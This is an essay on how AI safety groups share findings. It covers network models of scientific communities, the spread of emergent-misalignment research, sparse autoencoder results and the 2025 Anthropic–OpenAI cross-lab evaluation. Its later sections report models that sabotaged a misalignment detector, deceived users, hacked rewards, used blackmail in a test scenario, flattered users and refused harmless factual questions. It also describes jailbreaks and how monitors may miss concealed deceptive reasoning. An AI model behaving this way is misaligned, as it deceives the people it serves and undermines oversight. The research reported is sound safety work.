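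These figures assume that the approaches fail independently, and in AI safety they may not. Four methods for detecting deception might all depend on a model's written reasoning being an accurate account of what it is doing. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it is, and each method then has a 60 per cent chance of working, each has a 30 per cent chance overall. But the chance that at least one works is 49 per cent, compared with 76 per cent if the methods failed independently. Researchers who trained together and read the same papers may share more such assumptions than they realise. Four copies of one AI model, given the same problem and instructions, would probably share even more.

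Nelson was advising a single buyer, the Air Force, which could pay for four designs itself. Similarly, RECOVERY tested several drugs under one protocol. The value of variety is therefore an argument for separate groups only if people who share everything tend to converge on similar approaches.

### When everyone gives up on the better method

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives a small example of how this can happen. Four medical researchers can work on an old treatment that everyone understands or a new one that is in fact better. Each works on whichever treatment seems more promising, and only work on the new one produces evidence about it. At first, two of them, C and D, think the new treatment is probably better, so they test it. Each gets a slightly disappointing result, which is one and a half times as likely if the new treatment is worse than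 if it is better. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two thirds.

| Researcher | Initial confidence in the new treatment | After seeing only their own results | After seeing everyone's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 41% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 56% | 46% |

If the researchers share their results, all four now favour the old treatment, and nobody tests the new one again. If D hadn't heard about C's results, D would have run another experiment and might have discovered the mistake. Two such unlucky results occur together 16 per cent of the time, even though the new treatment is better.

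Zollman then simulated larger communities, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It works like this:

1. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence that the new method is better.
2. Each tries the method they currently favour 1,000 times and counts the successes. The old method succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent.
3. Each uses Bayes' rule to update on their own results and those of the scientists they are in contact with.
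4. They repeat this until everyone uses the old method, which ends all learning about the new one, or everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better.

Zollman compared a ring, in which each scientist hears only from the two on either side, with a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone. He also tried a wheel, which is a ring with one scientist in contact with all the others. In 10,000 runs for each network and size, scientists in the ring found the better method most often, those in the complete network least often, and those in the wheel in between. If one large developer's results reach every other safety group, that developer is much like the scientist at the hub of the wheel, whose unlucky results can mislead everyone.

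In a complete network of six scientists, about four times as many people changed methods after disappointing results as in the most reliable six-person network. When only one person was still testing the new method, the complete network was nearly three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round. Sparse networks limit the spread of unlucky results, but they also limit the spread of good information, so they learn much more slowly. Zollman concluded that people should prefer more isolated researchers if getting the right answer matters most, but may prefer more connected ones if they need an answer soon.

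Even in this model's sparse networks, results could influence everyone to some degree. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had just enough links to connect everyone, so removing any link would have split the community in two. Scientists also told their neighbours about every result, good or bad. By contrast, a developer that publishes only its successes gives other groups a biased sample of its work.

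### How hard the problem has to be

A difference of 0.1 percentage points is very hard to detect in 1,000 trials. Luck typically moves the observed success rate by about 1.6 points either way, so 47 per cent of the batches from the better method make it look worse than the old one. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with larger differences, other batch sizes and communities of up to 100 (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017).

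With ten scientists each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over a fully connected community shrank to less than two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. At that higher rate, a batch of 1,000 trials favours the worse method only about 6 per cent of the time, so a fully connected community hardly ever gives up on the better one.

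Larger communities also lose little accuracy by sharing. With 100 scientists and the original 0.1-point difference, the complete network found the better method in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring found it in all of them. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977, a difference of about 163 years if each round lasted a month.

Sparse communication therefore helps only when there are few researchers, each collects little data at a time, and the methods are nearly equal. Some AI safety work meets the first two conditions, since few groups do it and an expensive evaluation may allow only dozens of runs. Nearly equal methods are less common. Suppose a new monitoring method catches 60 per cent of bad behaviour, the old one catches 50 per cent, and each group tests 50 cases per round. A group's results in one round would wrongly favour the old method about 7 per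 cent of the time, close to the level at which Rosenstock and colleagues found no benefit from the ring. A comparison of two training methods would be much more like Zollman's original problem if it measured how often the resulting models do something that happens once in a thousand runs.

Rosenstock and colleagues also think there are better remedies for hard problems than giving researchers less information. If some scientists are stubborn, or sometimes test a method they consider inferior, the community keeps testing both methods while still using all the data. A rule about how much evidence the community needs before dropping a method would do the same. They point to other simulations in which connected communities did better because scientists explored more on their own, or because some members were just trying to persuade others. That last case could apply to developers, who have a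 commercial interest in some findings about their models.

### Teams searching for a good solution

Choosing between two methods is simpler than most research. Suppose a safety method involves 15 yes-or-no decisions, giving 32,768 possible versions, and the effect of each decision depends on several others. A researcher who changes one decision at a time and keeps every improvement will eventually reach a version that no single change can improve. A much better version may exist, but reaching it would mean changing several decisions, perhaps making the method worse along the way.

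David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this kind of search in 2007. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, explain that the simulated people copied the best solution among their contacts if it beat their own and otherwise tried a small change to their own. When everyone could see everyone else's solution, they soon settled on the same fairly good one and stopped improving. When they could see only their neighbours' solutions, they improved more slowly but ended up with better ones.

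Experiments with real people have supported both more and less sharing. For *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 web experiments in which teams of 16 people searched a map for hidden oil. Each player saw the choices of three others, but the number of steps a discovery needed to cross the team varied across eight networks. Teams did better in the networks where discoveries spread faster. Their members also explored more, although one would expect them to explore less if fast communication made people settle too early.

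Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different task. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students in teams of six tried to cure an imaginary virus by combining six ingredients, and the most effective cures depended on two intermediate discoveries. In some teams, all six members worked together. The other teams split into three pairs that exchanged members twice (*Collective minds*).

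*The pitfalls of knowing more* (ASU News, 2016) reports that 58 per cent of members of partly connected teams reached the most complex cures, while no members of fully connected teams did. These figures were more likely shares of teams than of members. If the 24 teams were split evenly between the two arrangements, 58 per cent would be seven teams out of twelve. The sample is small, but luck alone would rarely produce seven successes in one group and none in the other.

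The pairs worked apart long enough to make different discoveries, which the people who moved then brought together. A safety researcher who changes employers can do the same, with results that neither group would have reached alone. But the exchange was essential, and *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that in simulations of this kind an intermediate number of links can work best, because with too few nobody combines the separate advances.

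The experiment whose participants most resembled AI researchers was a data science competition. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, recruited 180 people with training in statistics and gave them problems such as predicting a large company's weekly sales. For that problem, participants chose which of 14 variables to include in a model, which gave 16,384 possible combinations. In each of the eight trials, two teams worked on the same problem from the same starting solutions. Members of one team could see the four best solutions in the whole team, while members of the other could see only the solutions of four fixed neighbours.

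After the first round, the average solution in the fully connected teams was 69 per cent better than in the sparse ones. After 15 rounds, the sparse team was ahead in all eight trials, and its best solution was on average 20 per cent better. Only the sparse teams ever found the best possible model, which they did in four of the trials. Members of both kinds of team tried new models equally often, but those in sparse teams started from more varied places.

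The competition's rules favoured this outcome. Members could add or remove only one variable at a time, and the software undid any change that made the model worse. The leader board also encouraged them to copy whoever was ahead. Brackbill and Centola chose these rules because they were interested in workplaces that reward steady improvement. A researcher who can try a strange idea for a few weeks without losing the old one has more freedom than the competition's members had.

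### Copying and collaborating

Barkoczi and Galesic thought the results conflicted partly because people had copied one another in different ways. They simulated 100 people in ten different networks. Each person looked at a few contacts and considered either the most successful contact's solution or the most common one. If it was better than their own solution, they switched to it. Otherwise, they tried a small change to their own.

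On complex problems, sparse networks gave better results when people copied their most successful contact, but well-connected networks did better when people copied the most common solution. Copying the most successful contact spreads a solution so quickly that slowing it down helps the team. Copying the majority is already slow, because only one person has a good new idea at first, and more connections help it spread. People who copied the most common solution among only three contacts did best on complex problems. On simple problems with a single peak, everyone eventually found the best solution, and copying the most successful contact got them there fastest.

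This fits what is known about the experiments. Mason and Watts's players were much more likely to copy a solution if two or three of their contacts had it than if only one did, while Brackbill and Centola's leader board drew people to the top scores. But Barkoczi and Galesic admit they don't know exactly what rule Mason and Watts's players followed. Their account also explains less about the virus experiment, where a team had to combine two discoveries, not just copy one good solution, to find the best cures.

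In all these simulations, people learn from each other only by adopting finished solutions. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, added a form of collaboration that is closer to a conversation between colleagues. People have different skills, so they notice different ways to improve the same solution. Someone who collaborates asks their contacts what they would try next if they were starting from that person's current solution, then takes the best suggestion.

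In simulations of 16 people who only copied each other, a sparse network did better than a complete one. On complex problems, the best solution they found was worse than if everyone had worked alone. When people only collaborated, the complete network did better, but weaker members were left behind because they never adopted what the best member had found. Akçakır and colleagues suggest that well-connected teams should collaborate first and copy later.

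AI safety groups both copy each other's work and collaborate on it. A published score that shows one monitoring method ahead of the rest encourages copying, while a description of how a method failed encourages collaboration if it is detailed enough for a stranger to suggest a fix. By this account, widely sharing unfinished work and failures is more useful than widely sharing early rankings, which could lead everyone to the same decent method.

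*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) similarly found, in an experiment with 16-person networks, that people in tightly knit clusters gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories to explain it. If safety researchers behave the same way, they should pool their data but be slower to agree on what it means.

These studies don't establish how much researchers should communicate. Zollman (2025), reviewing the field, calls the relationship between network structure and belief "quite complex". The experiments with people also used short games with quick, reliable scores, whereas an AI safety group may wait months for a result and then disagree with other groups about whether it counts as a success.

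### Different approaches and hidden results

Variety and secrecy should be considered separately, though people who defend a divided field often treat them as if they came together. The four approaches from the start of this section show why. Suppose there are four groups, each approach still has a 30 per cent chance of working, and any group that hears about a successful method can use it.

| What the groups do | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance that a given group ends up with a working method |
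|---|---|---|
| Try four approaches and share results | 76% | 76% |
| Try four approaches and hide results | 76% | 30% |
| Each pick an approach at random and hide plans and results | 61% | 30% |
| All try the same approach | 30% | 30% |

In the first two rows, all the benefit of variety comes from the groups choosing different approaches. Hiding the results adds nothing to that benefit and leaves most groups without the method that worked. The third row shows that secrecy can also reduce variety, because groups that don't know each other's plans will sometimes choose the same approach. Choosing at random, they would cover an average of 2.7 of the four approaches. Real groups would probably cover fewer, because several tend to choose the most obvious idea, as doctors did with hydroxychloroquine in 2020.

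Secrecy can still protect variety in the way Zollman described, when a researcher who hasn't heard about discouraging results keeps working on a good method. But the same ignorance also keeps people working on methods that have failed, so the benefit depends on luck. Having separate employers doesn't guarantee variety either. If Zollman's four researchers had worked for four employers and read each other's papers, they would still have reached the same conclusion and all dropped the better treatment.

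Separate groups are more useful when they have different reasons to persist. A director in charge of four teams can close three of the teams after reading two disappointing reports, whereas four groups with their own funders are harder to stop. A single coordinated effort could get some of the same protection by promising each team a fixed number of experiments before anyone reviews its funding. A team could then publish its early failures immediately and carry on, and the others could learn from them.

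## Published findings: two results that passed between AI safety groups

AI safety groups mostly learn about one another's work from publications. Two cases have been documented for long enough to show how well this works. The first is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that has learned a narrow bad task starts to behave badly in general. Other groups had reproduced and extended this finding within four months. The second is the *sparse autoencoder*, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. About a year and a half passed between the first papers on it and a developer's thorough public account of its shortcomings.

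### Insecure code, February 2025

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, discovered emergent misalignment by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they *fine-tuned* (further trained) GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT. The training data were 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. When they asked the fine-tuned model to rate itself out of 100, it gave the security of its code 15 and its own alignment 40. The alignment score led them to investigate further.

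The model refused to give a recipe for napalm, but when asked harmless questions, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or advised a bored user to take expired medicine. Its answers were clearly misaligned 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect less often, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when a question asked for code.

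The experiment already depended on another group's published work. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) traces the coding data to a 2024 paper led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Truthful AI adapted the examples for a different purpose and found something Hubinger's team had not been looking for.

### Two follow-ups in June

Four months later, researchers at Imperial College London and at OpenAI published their own experiments. The Imperial team, led by Edward Turner and Anna Soligo, looked for the simplest setting that would produce a strong effect. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips about extreme sports. A model with 14 billion parameters, small by commercial standards, gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of its answers were coherent. The team needed coherent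 answers because confused text can look malicious by chance. The models' small size probably helped other groups more than the higher rate of misaligned answers did, because a university team can train a small model on modest hardware and inspect every part of it.

Soligo and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model. They averaged its internal activity over misaligned answers and over good ones, and took the difference. Adding the resulting direction to a normal model's activity made it misbehave, and removing it from several differently trained models made them behave better.

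Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the insecure-code result, then trained models on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car repair. All of them caused broad misalignment. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a grader scores them, also caused it when the grader rewarded wrong answers. Earlier experiments had trained models on text that another model had written under instructions to be wrong, so the misalignment could have been copied along with the text. The reinforcement learning result ruled this out, because a grader's score carries far less information than a written answer.

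The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, turned each up or down, and found ten that strongly controlled misbehaviour. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. They argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, so the model also takes on their other behaviour.

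Wang and colleagues also found practical uses for this. The toxic persona became more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, a level at which ordinary tests still showed no misalignment. Just 120 examples of secure code brought a misaligned model almost back to normal.

Truthful AI could not have done this analysis of GPT-4o, because outsiders could fine-tune the model and question it but not see its internal activity. OpenAI could, but Truthful AI had noticed the effect first. The two groups also talked before publication. Wang and colleagues thank Truthful AI's founder, Owain Evans, for feedback on their work, along with Hubinger and several other Anthropic researchers.

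### From cheating on tests to sabotage

All these models had learned from deliberately bad data, which a developer would normally avoid. *Reward hacking* is a more realistic route to misalignment. A model hacks its reward when it earns a good score without doing the task, for example by altering the tests that check its code. In June 2025 Wang and colleagues reported on two models that had learned to do this. Both scored 0 per cent on the study's main test of misalignment, but they were more likely than comparison models to claim results from tools they didn't have and to remove safety checks.

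Anthropic published a larger study in November, nine months after Truthful AI's paper and five after OpenAI's. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the training used real coding environments from Claude's development. Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat and let it practise. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat and began to deceive users and cooperate with imaginary criminals. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but not in programming.

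Anthropic's results look worse than OpenAI's, but the two companies started from different models and used different tests, so the comparison doesn't show which results are typical. The companies agree that learning to cheat can lead a model to deceive and sabotage. Anthropic's main addition was to show this in training much like its own.

It also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly permits the bad behaviour. The idea seems to be that a model with permission to cheat no longer links cheating with being malicious. Two papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* had proposed this in October 2025. Tan and colleagues applied it to the insecure-code experiment. The other paper includes a small test in which training rewarded answers that were both playful and brief. Because the training prompt asked for brevity, the model later kept nearly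 all the playfulness and hardly any of the brevity. Anthropic describes Tan and colleagues' work as concurrent, credits them with the name, and mentions a third group that had been working on something similar.

By November Anthropic said it was using the technique in training Claude. But Tan and colleagues had already found that telling an inoculated model it was evil easily brought the bad behaviour back, and that a prompt merely mentioning writing insecure code brought some of it back. In April 2026 *Conditional misalignment* claimed more broadly that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. A developer that had adopted the technique in 2025 could read about both problems rather than discover them in its own product.

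### Checking the explanations

*Nature* published the Truthful AI paper in January 2026, eleven months after the preprint. By then other groups had been building on the preprint for most of a year, so journal publication did little to speed the result's spread. Expert comments in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) mention rates of up to about 50 per cent in newer models.

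That summer, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reported more critical tests in *An Emergent Mirage*. They repeatedly trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to cure it, and it stayed cured when they tried to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid cure disappeared. This casts some doubt on OpenAI's quick repair but doesn't refute it, because Rao and colleagues used a different model and kind of data.

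Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available models in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* and questioned both explanations from June 2025. They extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models, much as Soligo and colleagues had done. They then measured how similar the directions were, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones.

| Fine-tuning data compared | Model family | Average similarity |
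|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and odd artistic tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Risky financial advice and insecure code | Olmo | 0.18 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |

Soligo and colleagues' finding holds only for data in similar formats. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, the model became more misaligned. They also found that rewriting training data in another format, without changing its content, roughly halved the effect.

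They propose that a fine-tuned model behaves worst on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. Across twelve combinations of model and data, a question's distance from the training data had an average correlation of −0.73 with how malicious the answer was. The AI judge's scores correlated only moderately with human readers' scores (0.60), so the relationship is less exact than it may look. If it holds, a developer could predict which questions a new dataset would affect before training on it.

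Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defends the idea that fine-tuning strengthens an existing persona, and criticises contrary evidence for lacking controls. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that similar directions don't prove that the same model components are responsible. Over eighteen months, published work had established that the effect was real and that several early explanations were too broad.

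### Repetition and confirmation

Some of this work overlapped. Imperial and OpenAI both trained models on bad health advice in the spring of 2025. At least two groups developed inoculation prompting at the same time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, June 2026) reported that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how it would score afterwards. Li and colleagues published a similar result two months later.

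A single coordinated effort would probably have avoided some of this repetition, but it would have saved little. Fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples takes few resources compared with most AI research, and nearly every repetition changed the model, the data or the measurement. Two groups used health advice on different models, which showed that the result was not specific to one product. Rao and colleagues found the problem with answer length only because they repeated a procedure that seemed to work.

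They also wasted some effort. They tried a standard benchmark of harmful requests, saw little misalignment, and concluded that fine-tuning mainly changes how a model answers harmless questions. Truthful AI had learned this on its first attempts, when the model refused the napalm request, and had published comparisons showing it more than a year earlier. A colleague who had worked on the original experiment could have told them in a minute, but readers of a long paper may not notice such a detail until after they have made the mistake.

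### Sparse autoencoders as a shared tool

A language model represents each word it processes as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Any one number takes part in many unrelated concepts, so reading the list directly reveals little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the list as a sum of parts from a much larger dictionary:

activations ≈ f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + f₃·d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f measures how strongly that part is present. Training minimises the error in this sum plus a penalty on the total size of the f values, which forces most of them to zero for any given word. Researchers then read the texts that activate a part and try to work out what it represents, such as legal language or sarcasm.

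Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published a version of this method for language models in the autumn of 2023, within weeks of a very similar one from a team at Anthropic. In 2024 OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million parts on GPT-4. At Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues changed the design in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* because the usual penalty distorts the f values it is meant to thin out. DeepMind also released Gemma Scope, a large set of ready-made SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, so other groups did not have to train their own. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) cites it two years later.

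These groups quickly learned from one another's designs. But they mostly measured progress by standards internal to the method, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the activations with few parts. They couldn't check those parts against the model's true concepts because nobody knew what the true concepts were.

### DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team reported on using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for a practical task, detecting that a user wanted to do harm even when the request was disguised. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some with disguises that were not in the training set.

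The team compared the SAE detectors with a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results. This old method needs little compute and doesn't require anyone to interpret the model. On a scale where 1 means that the detector ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one, the linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Detectors built from a single SAE part did worse. Those with five or more parts came close on familiar prompts but did less well on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. The SAEs had also lost relevant information. A probe that used an SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one that used the original activations.

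The SAEs did help reveal that only the harmless examples in the data contained questions. One SAE feature that separated the two kinds of prompt well turned out to respond to question marks. Fixing this flaw in the data improved the test for both methods, so the final comparison understates how useful the SAEs were.

DeepMind's team gave basic SAE research a lower priority and moved towards comparing models before and after training, studying deliberately deceptive models, and interpreting models that reason in writing. It took other groups' failures into account as well as its own. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match SAEs across many datasets. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAEs. Other researchers had reported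 poor results when they used SAEs to make a model forget information. SAEBench, a shared set of tests for SAEs, adopted that task, so researchers could use it to measure later improvements.

These papers are not fully independent evidence, because two members of the DeepMind team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote the paper with Kantamneni. An earlier Anthropic study had instead found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse, and DeepMind's post discusses why. Anthropic's detector could use information from anywhere in a prompt, which may have mattered less for DeepMind's task because DeepMind's model gathered the relevant information near the end.

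### What other groups concluded

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected publicly that the test didn't measure what DeepMind wanted to know. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe at this task, and that some of the failures should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general, while others were evidence more about SAEs. He still expected interpretability to help where researchers have no labelled examples of the thought they want to find. DeepMind's researchers accepted much of this, and had already written in their post that they were unsure whether an ideal SAE should win.

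Three months later, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to find the toxic persona and became more optimistic about the method. The two groups' results conflict less than their reactions do. DeepMind had found SAEs poor at detecting a known concept but expected them to remain useful for investigating mysterious behaviour. OpenAI used one for that purpose, to form hypotheses about a behaviour it was trying to explain. OpenAI's procedure drew on earlier work at Anthropic on comparing models before and after fine-tuning.

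If a single research director had overseen both groups and accepted DeepMind's conclusion in March, they might have closed the project whose results OpenAI published in June. But DeepMind also suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, probably in part because of shared enthusiasm. A promising method with free tools attracts many groups at once, just as teams in the network experiments copied the leader.

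### Results that stay private

Kantamneni and colleagues noted in February 2025 that there were "surprisingly few negative results" about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in practical use. Their paper *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* was meant to supply some. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, members of the same team explain that their post from a few months earlier had been much more favourable to SAEs.

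Publishing only successes can mislead readers. Suppose 20 groups test a useless method and each has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding by luck. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one gets a publishable success. If the other groups don't report their failures, the method will appear to work.

Informal posts help because they take little effort to write. Google DeepMind's interpretability team copied Anthropic's practice of posting regular research updates, and used them for replications, negative results and engineering tips that didn't merit a paper. The team also published its March 2025 results this way. This is one reason to distrust counts of safety papers by developer, which would leave out DeepMind's most influential finding about SAEs and treat OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, with its dozens of experiments, as a single item.

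Training details are harder to share. Wang and colleagues released their bad-advice datasets and prompts, so other groups could repeat the fine-tuning. But they trained their SAE on part of GPT-4o's private training data and studied an internal version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. That version sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with ordinary problems. Nobody outside OpenAI could have discovered this if the team had not reported it.

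Commercial pressure gives developers reasons to leave such things out. Writing at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies cooperate more readily when they lose little if others don't reciprocate, and when everyone suffers from a failure. Emergent misalignment fits both conditions, because publishing it reveals hardly anything about how to build a better product, and a scandal over one company's malicious chatbot could hurt them all. Developers would be much less likely to publish a safety method that exposed how they train their best models.

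Research groups can also withhold details for security reasons. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could slip bad advice that looks harmless into a model's training data. The details that let another group replicate the effect would also help the attacker.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on AI risk since the 2000s, went furthest when it announced in 2018 that it would keep most new research private unless it had a specific reason to release it. MIRI feared that a better understanding of AI could also help people build dangerous systems sooner. It also wanted its researchers to pursue ideas without first deciding whether they were safe to publish, and to spend less time explaining unfinished work. These are reasonable concerns, but the policy meant that outsiders could not correct MIRI's mistakes or avoid repeating its failures. MIRI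 has since shifted its main effort to policy and public communication.

Even full publication does not give other groups access to the models. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (October 2026) tested a range of ChatGPT and Claude models, including current ones such as Anthropic's Fable. But its fine-tuned models, trained on insecure-code and reward-hacking data from other groups, were all versions of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released a year and a half earlier. Li and colleagues used only open models. If emergent misalignment is stronger in more capable models, as the early results suggested, these experiments may underestimate it in the newest ones, and only the developers can fine-tune those freely enough to find out.

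## Testing each other's models and agreeing on methods

A safety team that reads another group's paper learns how a test worked on that group's model. It can learn more if the other group runs the test on the team's own model, because the result may expose a weakness the team hadn't thought to look for. In a *cross-lab evaluation*, one developer runs its own safety tests on another's models. Anthropic and OpenAI carried out the first major one in June and early July 2025, each testing the other's models.

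Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with o3 and o4-mini, which are *reasoning models* that work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies also tested their own models for comparison and published their findings on the same day, 27 August.

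The companies ran the tests through the API, the interface that outside programmers use, so the results describe the models without the instructions and filters that ChatGPT and the Claude app add. Each company also relaxed some of the safety filters on its API, which would otherwise have interrupted the tests. Any caution built into the models by training remained.

The table gives the main results. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training.

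| Test | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,250 long conversations in which an AI auditor tempts the model to misbehave | Anthropic | o3 mostly as good as Claude or better; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with crimes |
| 50 open-ended attempts per model to get harmful answers | Anthropic | o3 no better than Claude |
| Keeping a password secret from the user | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100% |
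| 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 jailbreak versions | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of Claude, mostly because of grading errors |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude declined up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more up |
| 13 tasks that tempt the model to deceive, 100 runs each | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the companies |

Anthropic found no model "egregiously misaligned", but every model except o3 flattered users to some degree, and sometimes encouraged people who seemed to have delusions. In a scenario where a model could use blackmail, o3 did so in 9 per cent of samples and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Anthropic had to alter the scenario for these two models, so the figures aren't comparable with those for the others.

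Anthropic's first two tests gave conflicting results about o3. One test used long conversations in which a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual safety training played the user, working from 250 starting instructions. In the other, which was open-ended, an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 chose its own approach and mostly held short conversations. A company that had run only one of the two tests would have formed a different opinion of o3.

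Averages can also hide how deception is spread across tasks. A model that deceives every time in one of OpenAI's 13 tasks and never in the others has the same average as a model that deceives in 7.7 per cent of runs in every task. OpenAI therefore also counted the tasks in which it saw no deception. Even that count has a margin of error, because a model that deceives in 3 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of showing no deception in 100 runs. Pooling several groups' runs, as the steroid trials did with patients, would narrow that margin.

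### What each company learned

Anthropic's tests showed that OpenAI's models helped with misuse too readily and flattered users, but OpenAI says it was already working on both problems. It also welcomed outside confirmation that its reasoning models were the best behaved. OpenAI learned more from Anthropic's less conventional scenarios, which covered whistleblowing, bizarre behaviour and a tendency to drift into spiritual talk in very long conversations. OpenAI did not normally give these areas priority.

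OpenAI's tests showed several specific faults in Anthropic's models. Claude refused many harmless factual questions, including a request for a short biography of Sarah Fisher Ames, a nineteenth-century sculptor. Both Claude models were most vulnerable to a very simple jailbreak that asks how people did something harmful in the past. Sonnet 4 also tended to accept users' claims that its instructions had changed. Bowman and colleagues write in general terms that the results taught them about Claude's limitations, but they don't identify any fault that Anthropic's own tests had missed.

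OpenAI observed that o3's plans to deceive someone were usually explicit in its written reasoning, while Claude Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying when doing much the same thing. Either company would have found this difference hard to observe alone. Because of it, a monitor built by studying o3's reasoning could work badly on Claude.

Both companies also learned about the tests themselves. OpenAI used an automatic grader to decide whether a model had resisted each jailbreak. In one test, a landlord asked how to turn away certain tenants without admitting why. One Claude model refused and passed. Another answered with lawful criteria that apply to every tenant, and the grader wrongly marked it as a failure. Such errors affected all the models but were more common for Claude. OpenAI found them by reading a large number of answers, and concluded that they explained most of the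 apparent gap in jailbreak resistance between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models.

A developer's own tests can also make a competitor's model look safer than it is. OpenAI tested Claude with some prompts that its red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had discovered while working on particular OpenAI models. Claude did slightly better than o3, but it may have weaknesses that those prompts didn't reveal. Developing a test on one company's models doesn't always favor the other company's. OpenAI and Apollo Research had developed the deception tasks against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and Claude models still deceived about as often as OpenAI's.

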